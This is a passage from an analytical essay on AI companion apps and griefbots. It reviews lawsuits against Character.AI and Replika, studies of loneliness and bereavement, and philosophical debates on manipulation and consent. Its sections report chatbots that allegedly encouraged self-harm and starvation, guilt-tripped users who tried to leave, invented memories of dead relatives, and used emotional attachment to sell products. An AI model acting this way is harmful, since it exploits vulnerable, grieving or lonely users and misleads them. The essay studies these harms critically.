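The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after months of romantic conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued in 2024, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, but says it played no part in developing the products. Mills counts five settlements with families that month. Because the cases settled before trial, no court decided whether a chatbot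 caused any of these deaths.

Attachment is central to the Setzer case. The suit alleged that the chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Even if the allegations are true, this may not have been emotional leverage, meaning the use of a bond to reach a goal. A model that has learned to stay in character and agree with its user could reinforce a dangerous idea without having any goal. The bond would still matter, because a lonely teenager is likely to take such words more seriously from a partner than from a search engine.

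Several states investigated Character.AI after that lawsuit. The Illinois Attorney General says the states identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law. That is stronger evidence than a family's allegation because it came from an investigation, but it isn't a ruling.

In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the company's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana (not the De Freitas of the goodbye study). The state alleges that the company designed its products to entice children and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing. It also alleges that the products encourage suicide, self-injury, isolation and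 "psychological manipulation".

The public version of the complaint originally had many details blacked out. On 7 October Kentucky filed an unredacted version, which quotes conversations from 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and told them to starve themselves. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. Horwitz notes that the circumstances are unclear and that the filing doesn't give every user's age, although Kentucky alleges that some were children.

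Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and couldn't. This is weak evidence about how the chatbots behaved in 2025, because the company has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis.

If the quotations are accurate, they show a serious safety failure. But they are weak evidence of emotional leverage, because a chatbot that abuses a user isn't obviously using their affection to keep them. Kentucky's claim that the design prioritized engagement is more relevant, and internal documents would be better evidence for it than shocking transcripts. Such documents could show whether the company knew which replies made people stay, and what it did about those replies.

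The most direct accusation of using attachment to make money concerns Replika. In January 2025 three organisations sent the US Federal Trade Commission a complaint about Luka, Replika's maker. Mills reports that they accuse the company of faking testimonials, using manipulative tactics to sell upgrades and exploiting users' vulnerabilities. Anyone can send the commission such a complaint, which amounts to a request for an investigation.

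Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 for inadequate age checks, for processing emotional data without a sufficient legal basis, and for not being open about how it used data. Unlike the lawsuits, this is a regulator's finding, but it concerns the collection of intimate data and the protection of children. Mills doesn't report any finding that Replika manipulated its users.

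These cases can't show how common the harm is, because they come from the extreme end of a very large group of users. Families also sue only when they know about the conversations and suspect a connection. Nor can the cases show how many of the people harmed would have come to harm without a chatbot, since some had mental health problems or were isolated before they started using one.

This partly explains why companion apps can look so dangerous in court and tailored messages so weak in experiments. Both accounts can be accurate, because the experiments estimate an average effect on volunteers, most of whom had only just started using the system, while a lawsuit describes one person after months of use.

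### The benefits

Many people say companions help them, and some experiments support this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists better emotional wellbeing, greater autonomy and better relationships with other people among the possible benefits.

The best evidence is about loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did and more than watching YouTube videos did. In one of the studies, people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers attribute the relief mainly to feeling heard.

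That may be consistent with the four-week trial, which found no lasting benefit from a warm model but did find that people's mood improved immediately after a conversation. A companion may relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely in general. A phone call to a friend may also bring only brief relief, but the friend might suggest meeting up.

Other research links companions to more loneliness. Mills reports that a Stanford study published in August 2026 found that people with few offline contacts who turned to Character.AI for emotional support became lonelier and had lower wellbeing over time. They chose to seek that support, so the app may not have caused the change. People who are growing lonelier have more reason to look for a friend in an app, and something else, such as moving to a new town, could both make them lonelier and lead them to the app.

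AI companions also appeal to people who aren't alone. Eight of the 30 people Pang and colleagues interviewed saw an AI relationship as a complement to a human one. One of the 30, a married woman, called her companion her soulmate and her husband "the daily necessity".

Some interviewees also described recovery. The woman who had recreated her violent ex-boyfriend gradually turned the character into a supportive guide. She said it made her calmer at work and more confident, after a period when she had thought about suicide. Another woman believed her anxious attachment style had become healthier, and a third said she got on better with her human partner because the AI relieved some of her stress.

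However, eight of the 30 said that relying on AI had made them less interested in spending time with friends and family. One of the eight, a man who had been bullied at school, also said his companion had helped him recover from it. Another user's therapist had suggested she try talking to an AI, but later advised her not to depend on it too much. She told the interviewers that she had become more selfish, and that her partner and friends had noticed a change for the worse.

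Pang and colleagues explain these differences with what they call the AI amplifier effect. They argue that a companion strengthens the tendencies a user already has, so it helps users who are trying to recover but also makes users who avoid other people better at avoiding them. This fits the interviews and would help explain why average effects are small, because gains for some users could cancel out losses for others.

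The idea could fit almost any result, because the companion can be said to have amplified a strength if a user does well and a weakness if she does badly. The researchers also interviewed only people with an ongoing relationship, so they missed anyone who had quit because the companion was harming them or because they no longer needed it. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to measure people's moods and social habits before they start using a companion, use those measurements to predict who will benefit, and check a year later.

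## What has grief technology done so far?

A griefbot is the clearest case of a persona tailored to one user's attachment, because the user already knew and usually loved the person it imitates. It is also among the least studied cases. Three interview studies published since 2023 cover 52 people in total, a few of whom never used a griefbot.

### Services and prices

Early griefbots were personal projects. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, made a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died in an accident. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) describes several companies that now sell something similar. Project December lets customers text with a simulation of anybody, living or dead. HereAfter AI answers relatives' questions using stories a person recorded, and StoryFile does much the same with pre-recorded video interviews. Eternos made an interactive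 version of a terminally ill man to comfort his family.

These products differ in how much new material they generate. A StoryFile video can only replay what the person said on camera. A griefbot built on a language model writes new sentences, so it can respond to a grandchild's exam results, but it can also get facts wrong or recommend a product.

The startups work from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Many mourners supply less material and don't use a specialist service. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for at least a month, and 17 had used Doubao, ByteDance's general assistant. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) calls products like Replika and Character.AI "covert" griefbot services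 because people use them to imitate the dead, although the companies market them for something else. A user can type in a description, and the company may never know that the character is based on someone who died.

Prices for grief technology range from a few dollars for a text session to thousands for a custom video avatar, according to Spitale and Germani, who relied mostly on reports from 2024. In China, mourners could turn a photograph into a moving, speaking avatar for as little as ¥20, or about $3. One engineer there said he had helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" for the Tomb-Sweeping Festival. The market was still growing in October 2026, according to Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026).

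A company's incentives depend on how it charges the mourner. One that sells an avatar for a one-time fee gets its money whether or not she comes back. One that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep her talking, as a companion app does, and one that carries advertising also gains from influencing what she buys.

### What bereaved users report

Most of Li and Lan's interviewees said the conversations brought relief. They could grieve in private, at any hour, without wearing out their friends. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the imitation, it felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her, though she knew it wasn't real.

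Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, heard similar accounts from ten mourners, about half of whom had simulated the person they lost. One man had never been close to his father and wanted the conversation they hadn't managed to have. He found it "strangely therapeutic". A woman who simulated her father said it helped when she was alone late at night, but that talking to friends and family helped more.

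*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested two griefbots with 16 bereaved people in the United States, who spent about 20 minutes with each. One bot spoke as the dead person ("I miss you") and the other spoke about them in the third person. A researcher passed each message to GPT-4, checked the answer and entered it into a Zoom chat, so replies took 60 to 90 seconds. Despite the delay, participants were largely positive, and they tended to prefer the bot that spoke as the person.

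These users cared more about tone than accuracy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Would you chat with an AI ghost of a deceased loved one* reports that the bots sometimes made up facts about the dead person without spoiling the experience, but a wrong term of endearment such as "champ" put people off. One man stopped believing in the imitation of his stepfather after a single greeting his stepfather would never have used. This is consistent with the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a warm manner did much more to create attachment than memory did. A griefbot with the right manner could therefore probably tell users false things without losing their trust.

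Manning and colleagues designed the third-person bot to keep some distance between the user and the dead person. Several participants immediately addressed it as "grandma" or "grandpa" anyway. A notice telling users that they are talking to software might affect their behavior just as little.

All these accounts come from people who were open to the idea. Li and Lan's one-month minimum also excluded anyone who tried a griefbot and quickly gave up. Most people may be less open to it. *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age.’* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they wouldn't turn to a griefbot after losing a partner.

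The research also includes very few people who recreated a lost partner. Of the 52 people, one had recreated a fiancée and one a boyfriend. A widower used Replika as a new romantic partner, not as a copy of his wife. Ten of Manning and colleagues' 16 participants chose a grandparent. Their reactions to a short, slow text chat are weak evidence of how a widow would react if she could hear her husband's voice every evening.

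There appears to be no controlled trial of a griefbot, and no clinical study that followed griefbot users over time. Hatherley and colleagues, who are optimistic about using griefbots in therapy, say nobody knows whether the bots help, harm or make no difference. They suggest adding one to the "empty chair" exercise, in which a client speaks to the dead person as if they were in the room, then answers from that person's point of view. Studies have found that the exercise eases severe grief. But those findings may not apply to a version in which a griefbot supplies the answers, because composing them may be what helps the client.

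### Dependence and distress

Critics worry most about dependence, though so far it is mainly a fear rather than an observed harm. Some users share the fear. One of Manning and colleagues' participants doubted he would like the person he'd become if he used a griefbot for months, though most participants were more concerned about other people than about themselves. Several of Li and Lan's interviewees deliberately kept some distance from the imitations. One, who had created an imitation of a friend, was afraid of investing his feelings in it and getting hurt again. Hatherley and colleagues describe a hypothetical man who spends several hours a day with an imitation of his mother and needs therapy to stop.

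The few people whose use has been reported don't seem to have used these tools compulsively. Three people in Xygkou and colleagues' study used Project December to simulate someone, each for between 3 and 11 hours in total. A software engineer who built a bot of his father had used it on and off for five years, lately mostly for his daughters. These cases don't show how hard it would be to stop, and researchers haven't followed people who have stopped.

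Griefbots have caused distress. Hatherley and colleagues recount how an AI imitation of Christi Angel's dead partner told Angel, a practising Christian, that he was "in hell". Angel knew she was using an AI system, but said it felt like talking to him. Joshua Barbeau, who used Project December to imitate his fiancée eight years after her death, also said he knew it wasn't really her, but that emotions "are not an intellectual thing".

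Some philosophers compare this to make-believe. A theatregoer can cry at a death on stage without calling an ambulance, and a mourner can talk to a griefbot as if the person were present without believing it. The comparison explains how someone can be moved without being deceived. It leaves open whether they can also be influenced, because a griefbot, unlike a play, could ask them to renew a subscription at an emotional moment. Angel's and Barbeau's accounts make it plausible that the widow would find it hard to refuse her husband's voice even if she knew a machine produced it. But nobody has measured whether users buy or agree to things because a griefbot suggested them.

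### Invented memories

One of Li and Lan's interviewees showed an old photograph to software imitating her dead grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up, but only her grandmother could have told her.

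The philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" in a November 2026 paper, according to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026). The scarf case shows how griefbots could plant false memories, but it doesn't establish that they do, since it is a single case and the woman was suspicious of it. Li and Lan cite separate research in which AI-edited images and videos gave people false memories. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found that users of Character.AI have warned each other that a bot might overwrite their real memories.

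Users also change the record of the person who died. The woman with the photograph kept family secrets out of her grandmother's profile. Another interviewee said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. People have always idealised the dead, but a griefbot repeats the edited version to them in conversation for months.

If a griefbot invents a memory of a scarf, it does no harm. But suppose a widow asks whether her husband wanted her to keep the house, and the griefbot invents a conversation in which he said yes. She might then keep it out of loyalty to him, even though he never had that wish.

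### Three imagined services

Much of the debate about griefbots refers to three invented companies in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024). The paper distinguishes three roles: the data donor, whose messages and recordings go into the bot; the data recipient, who holds that material after the donor's death; and the service interactant, who is meant to talk to the bot. If a widow made a griefbot from her husband's voicemails, he would be the donor and she would be both recipient and interactant.

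Their first company, MaNana, imitates dead grandmothers. Bianca, who is 35, uploads messages from her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. She can't afford the €50 monthly fee, so she picks the free version with ads. One evening she calls the bot while cooking Laura's recipe for spaghetti carbonara, and it advises her to order a portion from a food delivery service instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother. She wants to say a proper goodbye, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the bot.

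Researchers have yet to document a real griefbot that advertises in this way. The imagined advert is also unconvincing, because Laura would never have suggested a takeaway and Bianca notices at once. Manning and colleagues' findings suggest that an advert in character would be harder to resist. *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* (Lindemann, 2022) gives an imaginary example in which a bot that has learned its user's taste in clothes sends her a link to a T-shirt and tells her, in her grandmother's style, that it would look gorgeous on her. This example illustrates emotional leverage better, since the user has no reason to stop and think.

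Paren't, the second company, makes bots for bereaved children. Anna, who is dying, trains one for her eight-year-old son Sam. After her death it comforts him, but when he refers to her in the past tense, it corrects him and says she will always be there. Later it describes an upcoming meeting in person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska knew of no griefbot company that targeted children, but noted that most general AI services had no age limit. The nearest real case is the engineer whose daughters talk to the imitation of their grandfather. He explains things when it can't answer their questions. He reports no harm, though a father's account of one family is weak evidence either way.

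In the last scenario, Henry, aged 67, secretly makes a bot of himself with a service called Stay and names his adult children as its users. His son ignores the invitation and receives a stream of reminders, some written by the bot. His daughter finds the conversations comforting at first and then exhausting. When they ask Stay to switch the bot off, the company refuses because Henry has paid for 20 years in advance. This case is also invented, but existing technology and a badly written contract would be enough to produce it.

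Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies restrict griefbots to adults, explain the risks before the first conversation, and provide a respectful way to retire a bot. They also propose mutual consent, so that neither Henry's children nor Laura could become part of such a project without agreeing to it.

### Griefbots as medical devices

Lindemann would regulate griefbots as medical devices. She argues that in ordinary grief, a relationship with a living person gradually becomes a fairly secure inner sense of that person's presence. A griefbot keeps part of the relationship outside the mourner, in a commercial product. If a widow depends on that product to feel close to her husband, cancelling it would mean losing part of him again. She would then be likely to keep paying if the price rose, and to trust the bot's recommendations.

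Lindemann's proposal would require a company to prove that its griefbot was safe and helped people with prolonged grief disorder. The disorder is intense, disabling grief that lasts at least 6 or 12 months, depending on the diagnostic manual. Xygkou and colleagues estimate that it affects about 10% of bereaved people. Only patients with the diagnosis could use a griefbot, under professional supervision. The rules on patient data would prevent a company from using their conversations for hidden advertising.

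Lindemann acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence on how griefbots affect grief. The harm she describes is a prediction, and her evidence for a benefit is one Korean mother, Jang Ji-sung, who met a virtual version of her dead daughter for a television documentary in 2020. Jang found the meeting distressing but felt she could finally say goodbye. Because it was a single scripted meeting in virtual reality, it is better evidence for the benefit of a staged farewell than for that of a chatbot that is always available.

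After the press reported Barbeau's story in 2021, OpenAI reportedly cut off Project December's access to GPT-3, and the platform had to suspend its service until it had its own technology. Lindemann expects a sudden loss like this to return mourners to an earlier stage of grief, but nobody seems to have studied the people who were using Project December at the time.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska call the medical-device proposal too restrictive, but also too narrow, because it applies only to griefbots meant to treat grief. Bianca was no longer grieving and wanted company, yet the advert still exploited her love for her grandmother. Hatherley and colleagues see a practical problem, because a regulator could classify Project December as a medical device but could hardly do the same with Replika or a general assistant. A rule for specialist services would have missed most of Li and Lan's interviewees,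 who used the general assistant Doubao.

Limiting griefbots to people with prolonged grief disorder may also limit them to the patients they could hurt most, if Lindemann is right that a griefbot can delay acceptance of a death. Supervision would reduce that risk, and therapists already avoid using imaginary conversations with some high-risk patients. The proposal makes most sense for a company that claims to treat grief, because it should have to prove that claim.

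### In court and on television

Imitations of the dead have also addressed people who never knew them. In 2025 the family of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage incident in Arizona, made an AI video of him for his killer's sentencing hearing. In it he appeared to speak to his killer and forgive him. The judge said he "loved that AI". Spitale and Germani describe this use of AI as probably a legal first in the United States.

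The judge's comment shows that the video impressed him, but not that it changed the sentence. American courts already let relatives describe how a death has affected them. The video went further by attributing a statement of forgiveness to Pelkey himself. His family may well have judged his character correctly, but he couldn't confirm the statement, and no lawyer could question him about what he meant, as they could with a witness.

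That year, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an imitation of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Oliver's parents had created it as part of their campaign for gun control and first used it in private, to hear their son's voice again. In China, the technology company SenseTime had a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, give a speech months after his death.

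Any influence in these cases worked differently from the way a griefbot might influence a widow. Most of Acosta's viewers had never met Oliver, so their sympathy came from his story and seeing his face rather than from an attachment to him. His parents were attached to him, and they controlled the imitation. None of the organisers appears to have measured whether an audience changed its mind.

But a public imitation can hurt people who were attached to the person. When fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an AI video of him without asking his parents, his parents were outraged, saying it "exposed scars". This documented harm fell on people who had not chosen to use a griefbot. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would keep griefbots of private individuals off social media and other public sites so that relatives don't come across one unexpectedly.

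### The consent of the dead

The simplest cases are those in which the person helped create their own AI persona. Someone who records stories for HereAfter AI knows what the stories are for, and the journalist David Kushner made an AI version of his 92-year-old mother while she was still alive. Spitale and Germani want every griefbot to be based on a decision the person made before death, with limits on its data, its purposes and who may use it. For instance, a husband could let his wife use his voicemails but forbid companies to advertise in his voice.

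A person who consents to a griefbot of themselves can't approve each sentence in advance. Spitale and Germani point out that a person might be happy for relatives to read their diary but not for an AI to generate new statements from it. Even a griefbot made with full consent may misrepresent the person, because there was too little material to build it from or because the user wanted somebody kinder. Hatherley and colleagues defend some departures from the real person in therapy. A patient trying to forgive an abusive parent may need an imitation without the abuse, and actors who play historical figures take similar liberties.

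Most people have died without leaving instructions, and often no law settles the matter. The GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, doesn't cover the data of the dead. In practice, whoever has the messages often decides. That may be a widow, an estranged brother or, for someone famous, thousands of fans. Giving the next of kin a veto would have helped Qiao's parents, but it would be less useful when a family disagrees or when the next of kin is the person the deceased would have trusted least.

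The philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi argue that digital afterlife companies should treat a dead person's data much as museums treat human remains, and never only as a source of profit. They would ban services from recreating dead friends and relatives who had not consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska share their concern for the dignity of the dead but don't think a ban is feasible, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They prefer to have the service ask questions while the user builds the bot, such as whether the person ever said how they wanted to be remembered.

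Spitale and Germani summarise them as requiring consent from the donor or next of kin before anyone makes a griefbot. The original is more permissive. It urges companies to encourage explicit consent but accepts that some griefbots will be made without it.

The case against a ban has become stronger since 2024, because a mourner can now make a passable griefbot by describing someone to an assistant already on her phone. Enforcing a ban on that would mean monitoring private conversations about the dead. This objection is much weaker for companies that advertise through a griefbot or publish one, because they act knowingly and in public, and a regulator could reasonably ask them for signed consent. OpenAI's 2023 rules took a middle course, requiring anyone who simulated a real person, other than a historical public figure, either to have explicit consent or to label the result clearly as "simulated"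 or "parody". Bianca already knew that her grandmother Laura hadn't recommended the takeaway, so a label would add nothing for her, and it wouldn't settle whether Laura would have agreed to advertise it.

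## Can a user consent to this kind of influence?

Even if the widow's husband had signed a form letting a company use his voice, she would still have to agree to its effect on her. She can be clear-headed when she decides to set up the persona, but when it later suggests something, such as another year of films, she has to decide while hearing the suggestion in his voice. Choosing the voice might or might not count as agreeing in advance to its influence on those later decisions.

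Doctors and medical researchers have long dealt with questions of consent. They usually treat consent as valid only if the person has the relevant information, is capable of deciding, decides voluntarily, and is free to withdraw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), most medical ethicists also think that manipulation undermines consent, but they disagree about how to recognise it.

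### The four conditions

The widow knows that her husband is dead and that software produces his voice. She may not know whether the company earns money from what she buys, or whether it has tested which of his phrases people find hardest to refuse. She also can't know how strongly the voice will affect what she buys, since nobody seems to have measured it. That needn't rule out consent, because people can consent to drug trials with unknown risks if the researchers tell them the risks are unknown. But if the company has compared how often customers renew with cloned and stock voices and hasn't told her the results, it is withholding what she most needs to know.

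Capacity is the ability to understand and weigh a decision. Grief doesn't usually remove it, and newly bereaved people arrange funerals and sell houses. But capacity can vary from one evening to the next, and a sign-up form records it only once. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small percentage of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis and the chatbots often responded badly. Someone who had capacity when she agreed in March may lack it at two in the morning on her wedding anniversary, and the company may have evidence of that in the conversation itself.

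Nobody forces the widow to use the service, though loneliness may push her towards it. Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app* (2025) cites a poll in which nearly a third of American adults felt lonely at least once a week. If loneliness made a choice involuntary, these people couldn't validly consent to other things they do for company, such as joining a choir.

A widow's freedom is at more risk once she has a persona that speaks in her husband's voice. In their 1986 history of informed consent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation, because the patient could refuse but would find it awkward and difficult.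 A widow who renews her subscription because she can't bear to disappoint the voice is in much the same position, except that refusing can't damage her relationship with her husband.

Companion apps have interfered most clearly with the freedom to withdraw, by responding to goodbyes with guilt-tripping or hints of something the user will miss. De Freitas and colleagues also describe how online services make it hard to close an account, for example by allowing deletion only from a desktop browser. For the widow, losing the voice is a bigger obstacle to leaving. That loss doesn't invalidate her consent by itself, since a patient who leaves a drug trial may also lose a treatment that works. Her consent becomes questionable when the company makes leaving even harder in order to keep her.

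### What choosing the voice covers

People consent to particular things. A patient who agrees to an operation on her knee hasn't agreed to one on her hip, even if the surgeon thinks she needs it. The widow chose her husband's voice for company, and perhaps to hear him read her the weather.

That choice does not seem to cover sales messages. The company's interests can conflict with hers, and she chose the voice for the same qualities that make it hard to refuse. She could agree to sales messages separately, for instance in return for a lower price, but she would have to do so knowingly. She wouldn't learn from a clause about "personalised offers" that they would come in her husband's voice.

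Health advice to a widow from a persona with her late husband's voice is a less clear case, because it may do her good. If she keeps forgetting her blood pressure tablets and asks the persona to remind her, she has chosen both the goal and the method, and there is little to object to. If an insurer pays for the persona to talk her into a cheaper drug, she has chosen neither, and she may trust the advice because of her long marriage rather than any medical evidence. A persona that starts repeatedly urging her to drink less, unprompted, falls between these cases. It may be right about the drinking, but an improvement in her health wouldn't settle whether the company should have asked her first.

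The widow can't meaningfully agree to let the voice discourage her from leaving. Her continued use counts as consent only because she could stop, and the voice makes stopping harder if it pleads with her whenever she tries. There may be a narrow exception if she asks the service to talk her out of quitting in a temper, as people sometimes ask friends to talk them out of impulsive decisions. That would justify reminding her once, in a stock voice, of what she had said.

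### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues drew on several philosophers to define manipulation. These philosophers mostly agree about ordinary tricks but disagree about a user who knows exactly what she is talking to.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that an influence must be hidden to be manipulative. They imagine a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, she may give in, but they have only tempted her, because she knows what they are doing and can take it into account. Suppose other friends know she worries about her weight and secretly try to keep her sober by posting articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. They have manipulated her, even though she makes the better choice. Susser and colleagues object to this because people want their decisions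 to be their own, and these friends steered hers without her knowledge.

On this view, the widow's knowledge that the voice is artificial counts in the company's favour. She can think, "They're using his voice to get me to renew," and discount it. But the company can still hide its influence behind a voice that she recognises as fake. Susser and colleagues point out that people rely on reasonable assumptions about why things are as they are. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet assumes that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had paid the officials to move smokers on to drink, its influence would be hidden even though the picture was in plain view. The widow may similarly assume that the renewal reminder comes in her husband's voice because every message does. She would be wrong if the company used the voice only for renewals, or timed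 the call for the evening of their anniversary.

Susser and colleagues apply the same test to Uber, whose app asked drivers who were logging off whether they were sure and urged them to keep earning. They consider this pressure but not manipulation, because drivers could see what the company was doing. They would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly timed the messages to a driver's unpaid bills. By the same reasoning, a companion is manipulating its user if it secretly saves its pleas to stay for the user's worst evenings, but not if it begs openly. Many people would find it hard to accept that open begging isn't manipulation.

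The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at what the influence does to the person's mind. In a 1996 paper, he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these standards. On this account, knowing how a tactic works doesn't protect someone if it works anyway. The widow's tenderness on hearing her husband suits the situation, but guilt about refusing him doesn't, because he is dead and the renewal makes no difference to him. If the company tries to make her feel guilty, it is manipulating her, even if a notice on the screen explains the tactic.

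But she might feel no misplaced guilt and simply give in. Noggle's 2025 version of the theory tries to cover such cases by treating manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion, or acting against one's own better judgement (akrasia). If the widow has decided she doesn't watch enough films to justify the price, but renews because she can't resist her husband's voice, she has made the last kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it remains to be seen whether this explanation of pressure will convince other philosophers. It can also be hard to say whether she has made a mistake if she thinks of the fee as the price of a few minutes with him.

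She might also have renewed no matter who asked. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as getting people to do things they weren't initially inclined to do, which suggests that nobody manipulated her in that case. Susser and colleagues disagree, because a hidden influence interferes with how she decides even if her decision is the same.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert on targeted advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children and knows why she is seeing the adverts, yet she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the advertisers have manipulated her. Susser and colleagues would presumably say that she was moved by bad reasons, as they say of people who give in to an obvious guilt trip.

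Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. Users would then seem to have a duty to be alert, and educating the public would look like a complete solution. *Online Manipulation* partly avoids this objection because it judges a company by whether its practices are designed to be hidden and to exploit people's weaknesses, not by whether each user notices. The objection still applies when a company hides nothing.

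Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons they have for doing it. A company that tries out voices and keeps whichever one brings in the most renewals fits this description, whatever the widow knows. The idea also extends naturally to software that finds a tactic by trial and error, whereas Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires somebody to intend it. But the definition is so broad that it includes parents who get a small child to cooperate by whatever means work, which Klenk suspects is often permissible. Showing that a renewal call is manipulative in his sense therefore doesn't show that it is wrong.

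A hidden purpose can undermine the widow's consent to renew, and so can pressure that she sees but can hardly resist. The first leaves her without relevant information, and the second makes her decision less voluntary. This is true whichever of these philosophers' definitions of manipulation is best, including Susser and colleagues' view that only the hidden purpose counts.

### Telling users what they already know

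American lawmakers have mostly responded to companion apps with bills that would require the apps to remind users that they are talking to software. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thinks this misunderstands how people use chatbots. In Karpas's (2026) podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Luria says that almost all users realise they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond.

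Luria's view has a lot of support. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion* traces it back to ELIZA, a simple 1966 chatbot whose users attributed emotions and empathy to it even when they knew it was a machine. Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) quotes a Reddit user with an AI partner: "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her."

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human might even do harm. The State News (2026) describes an opinion piece that argues they could make users more dependent, and quotes someone who expects that a reminder would make them feel lonelier, because they would already know this and have nobody else to talk to. That is a plausible guess rather than an experimental result.

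In the same podcast, De Freitas makes the different point that people aren't very good at noticing when an app uses their fear of missing out to keep them talking. He says regulators may want to define which unnoticed tactics are acceptable. A notice that says "This is an AI" doesn't give these users the information they lack. The widow would learn much more from "We are using your husband's voice for this call because customers refuse it less often." It would also be useful for the company to tell her who was paying for a recommendation, or why the call came on her anniversary.

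The case against disclosure is strongest when the notice only repeats what users already know. More informative notices would address most of Susser and colleagues' concerns and might embarrass some companies into dropping a tactic. They wouldn't help someone in Zaire's position, who understands the tactic but is still affected by it. An expert quoted in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* doubts that disclosure and consent are meaningful or fair for AI companions at all, because they shift responsibility to users without making the products much safer.

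### Agreeing once to something that changes her

A companion can change what its user wants, so she is less able than a borrower usually is to predict what she will want next year. In the four-week trial, people who had used a warm model were more interested in future AI companionship than people who had used a cold one. Before the widow starts, she can't know what living with the voice is like. A year later she knows, but her opinion now depends partly on an attachment that the product has sustained. It isn't obvious whether her earlier or later opinion should count.

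Change doesn't invalidate consent by itself, since people can consent to marriage, degrees and children, all of which alter what they want. An AI companion is different because its provider controls the change. Lange argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that a relationship with an AI companion has three parties, because the provider controls what the companion is. A living husband also changes, but no company can change him overnight. Lange concludes that relationships with AI companions lack the structure that the norms of personal relationships depend on. The widow can't hold the voice to a promise if the company is free to change what the voice remembers and wants.

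If that is right, her consent in January covers the persona she was offered then. It might reasonably extend to an update in June that fixes the pronunciation of her name, but it wouldn't extend to one that makes the voice more affectionate or has the persona sell products.

*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that chatbots act as if they care and invite users to confide in them in ways that can both support and undermine users' autonomy. A conversation about money may help the widow understand her bills, but also give the company a list of her worries. She may welcome the help without wanting the company to use that list.

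It would help for the company to ask her again from time to time, as long as it doesn't ask in her husband's voice. If that voice asks whether she would like to keep it, her answer is poor evidence of what she wants. A letter or a stock voice would be better. She could also set limits, such as an hour a day, at the start, when the persona has had the least effect on her. The expert quoted by Stanford Law School thinks time spent with a companion is probably a key sign of unhealthy use. Six months later she may want to lift the limit, and the company will have to choose between her earlier and current wishes. Making her wait a day before the change takes effect would give some weight to both.

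### Films, friends and comfort

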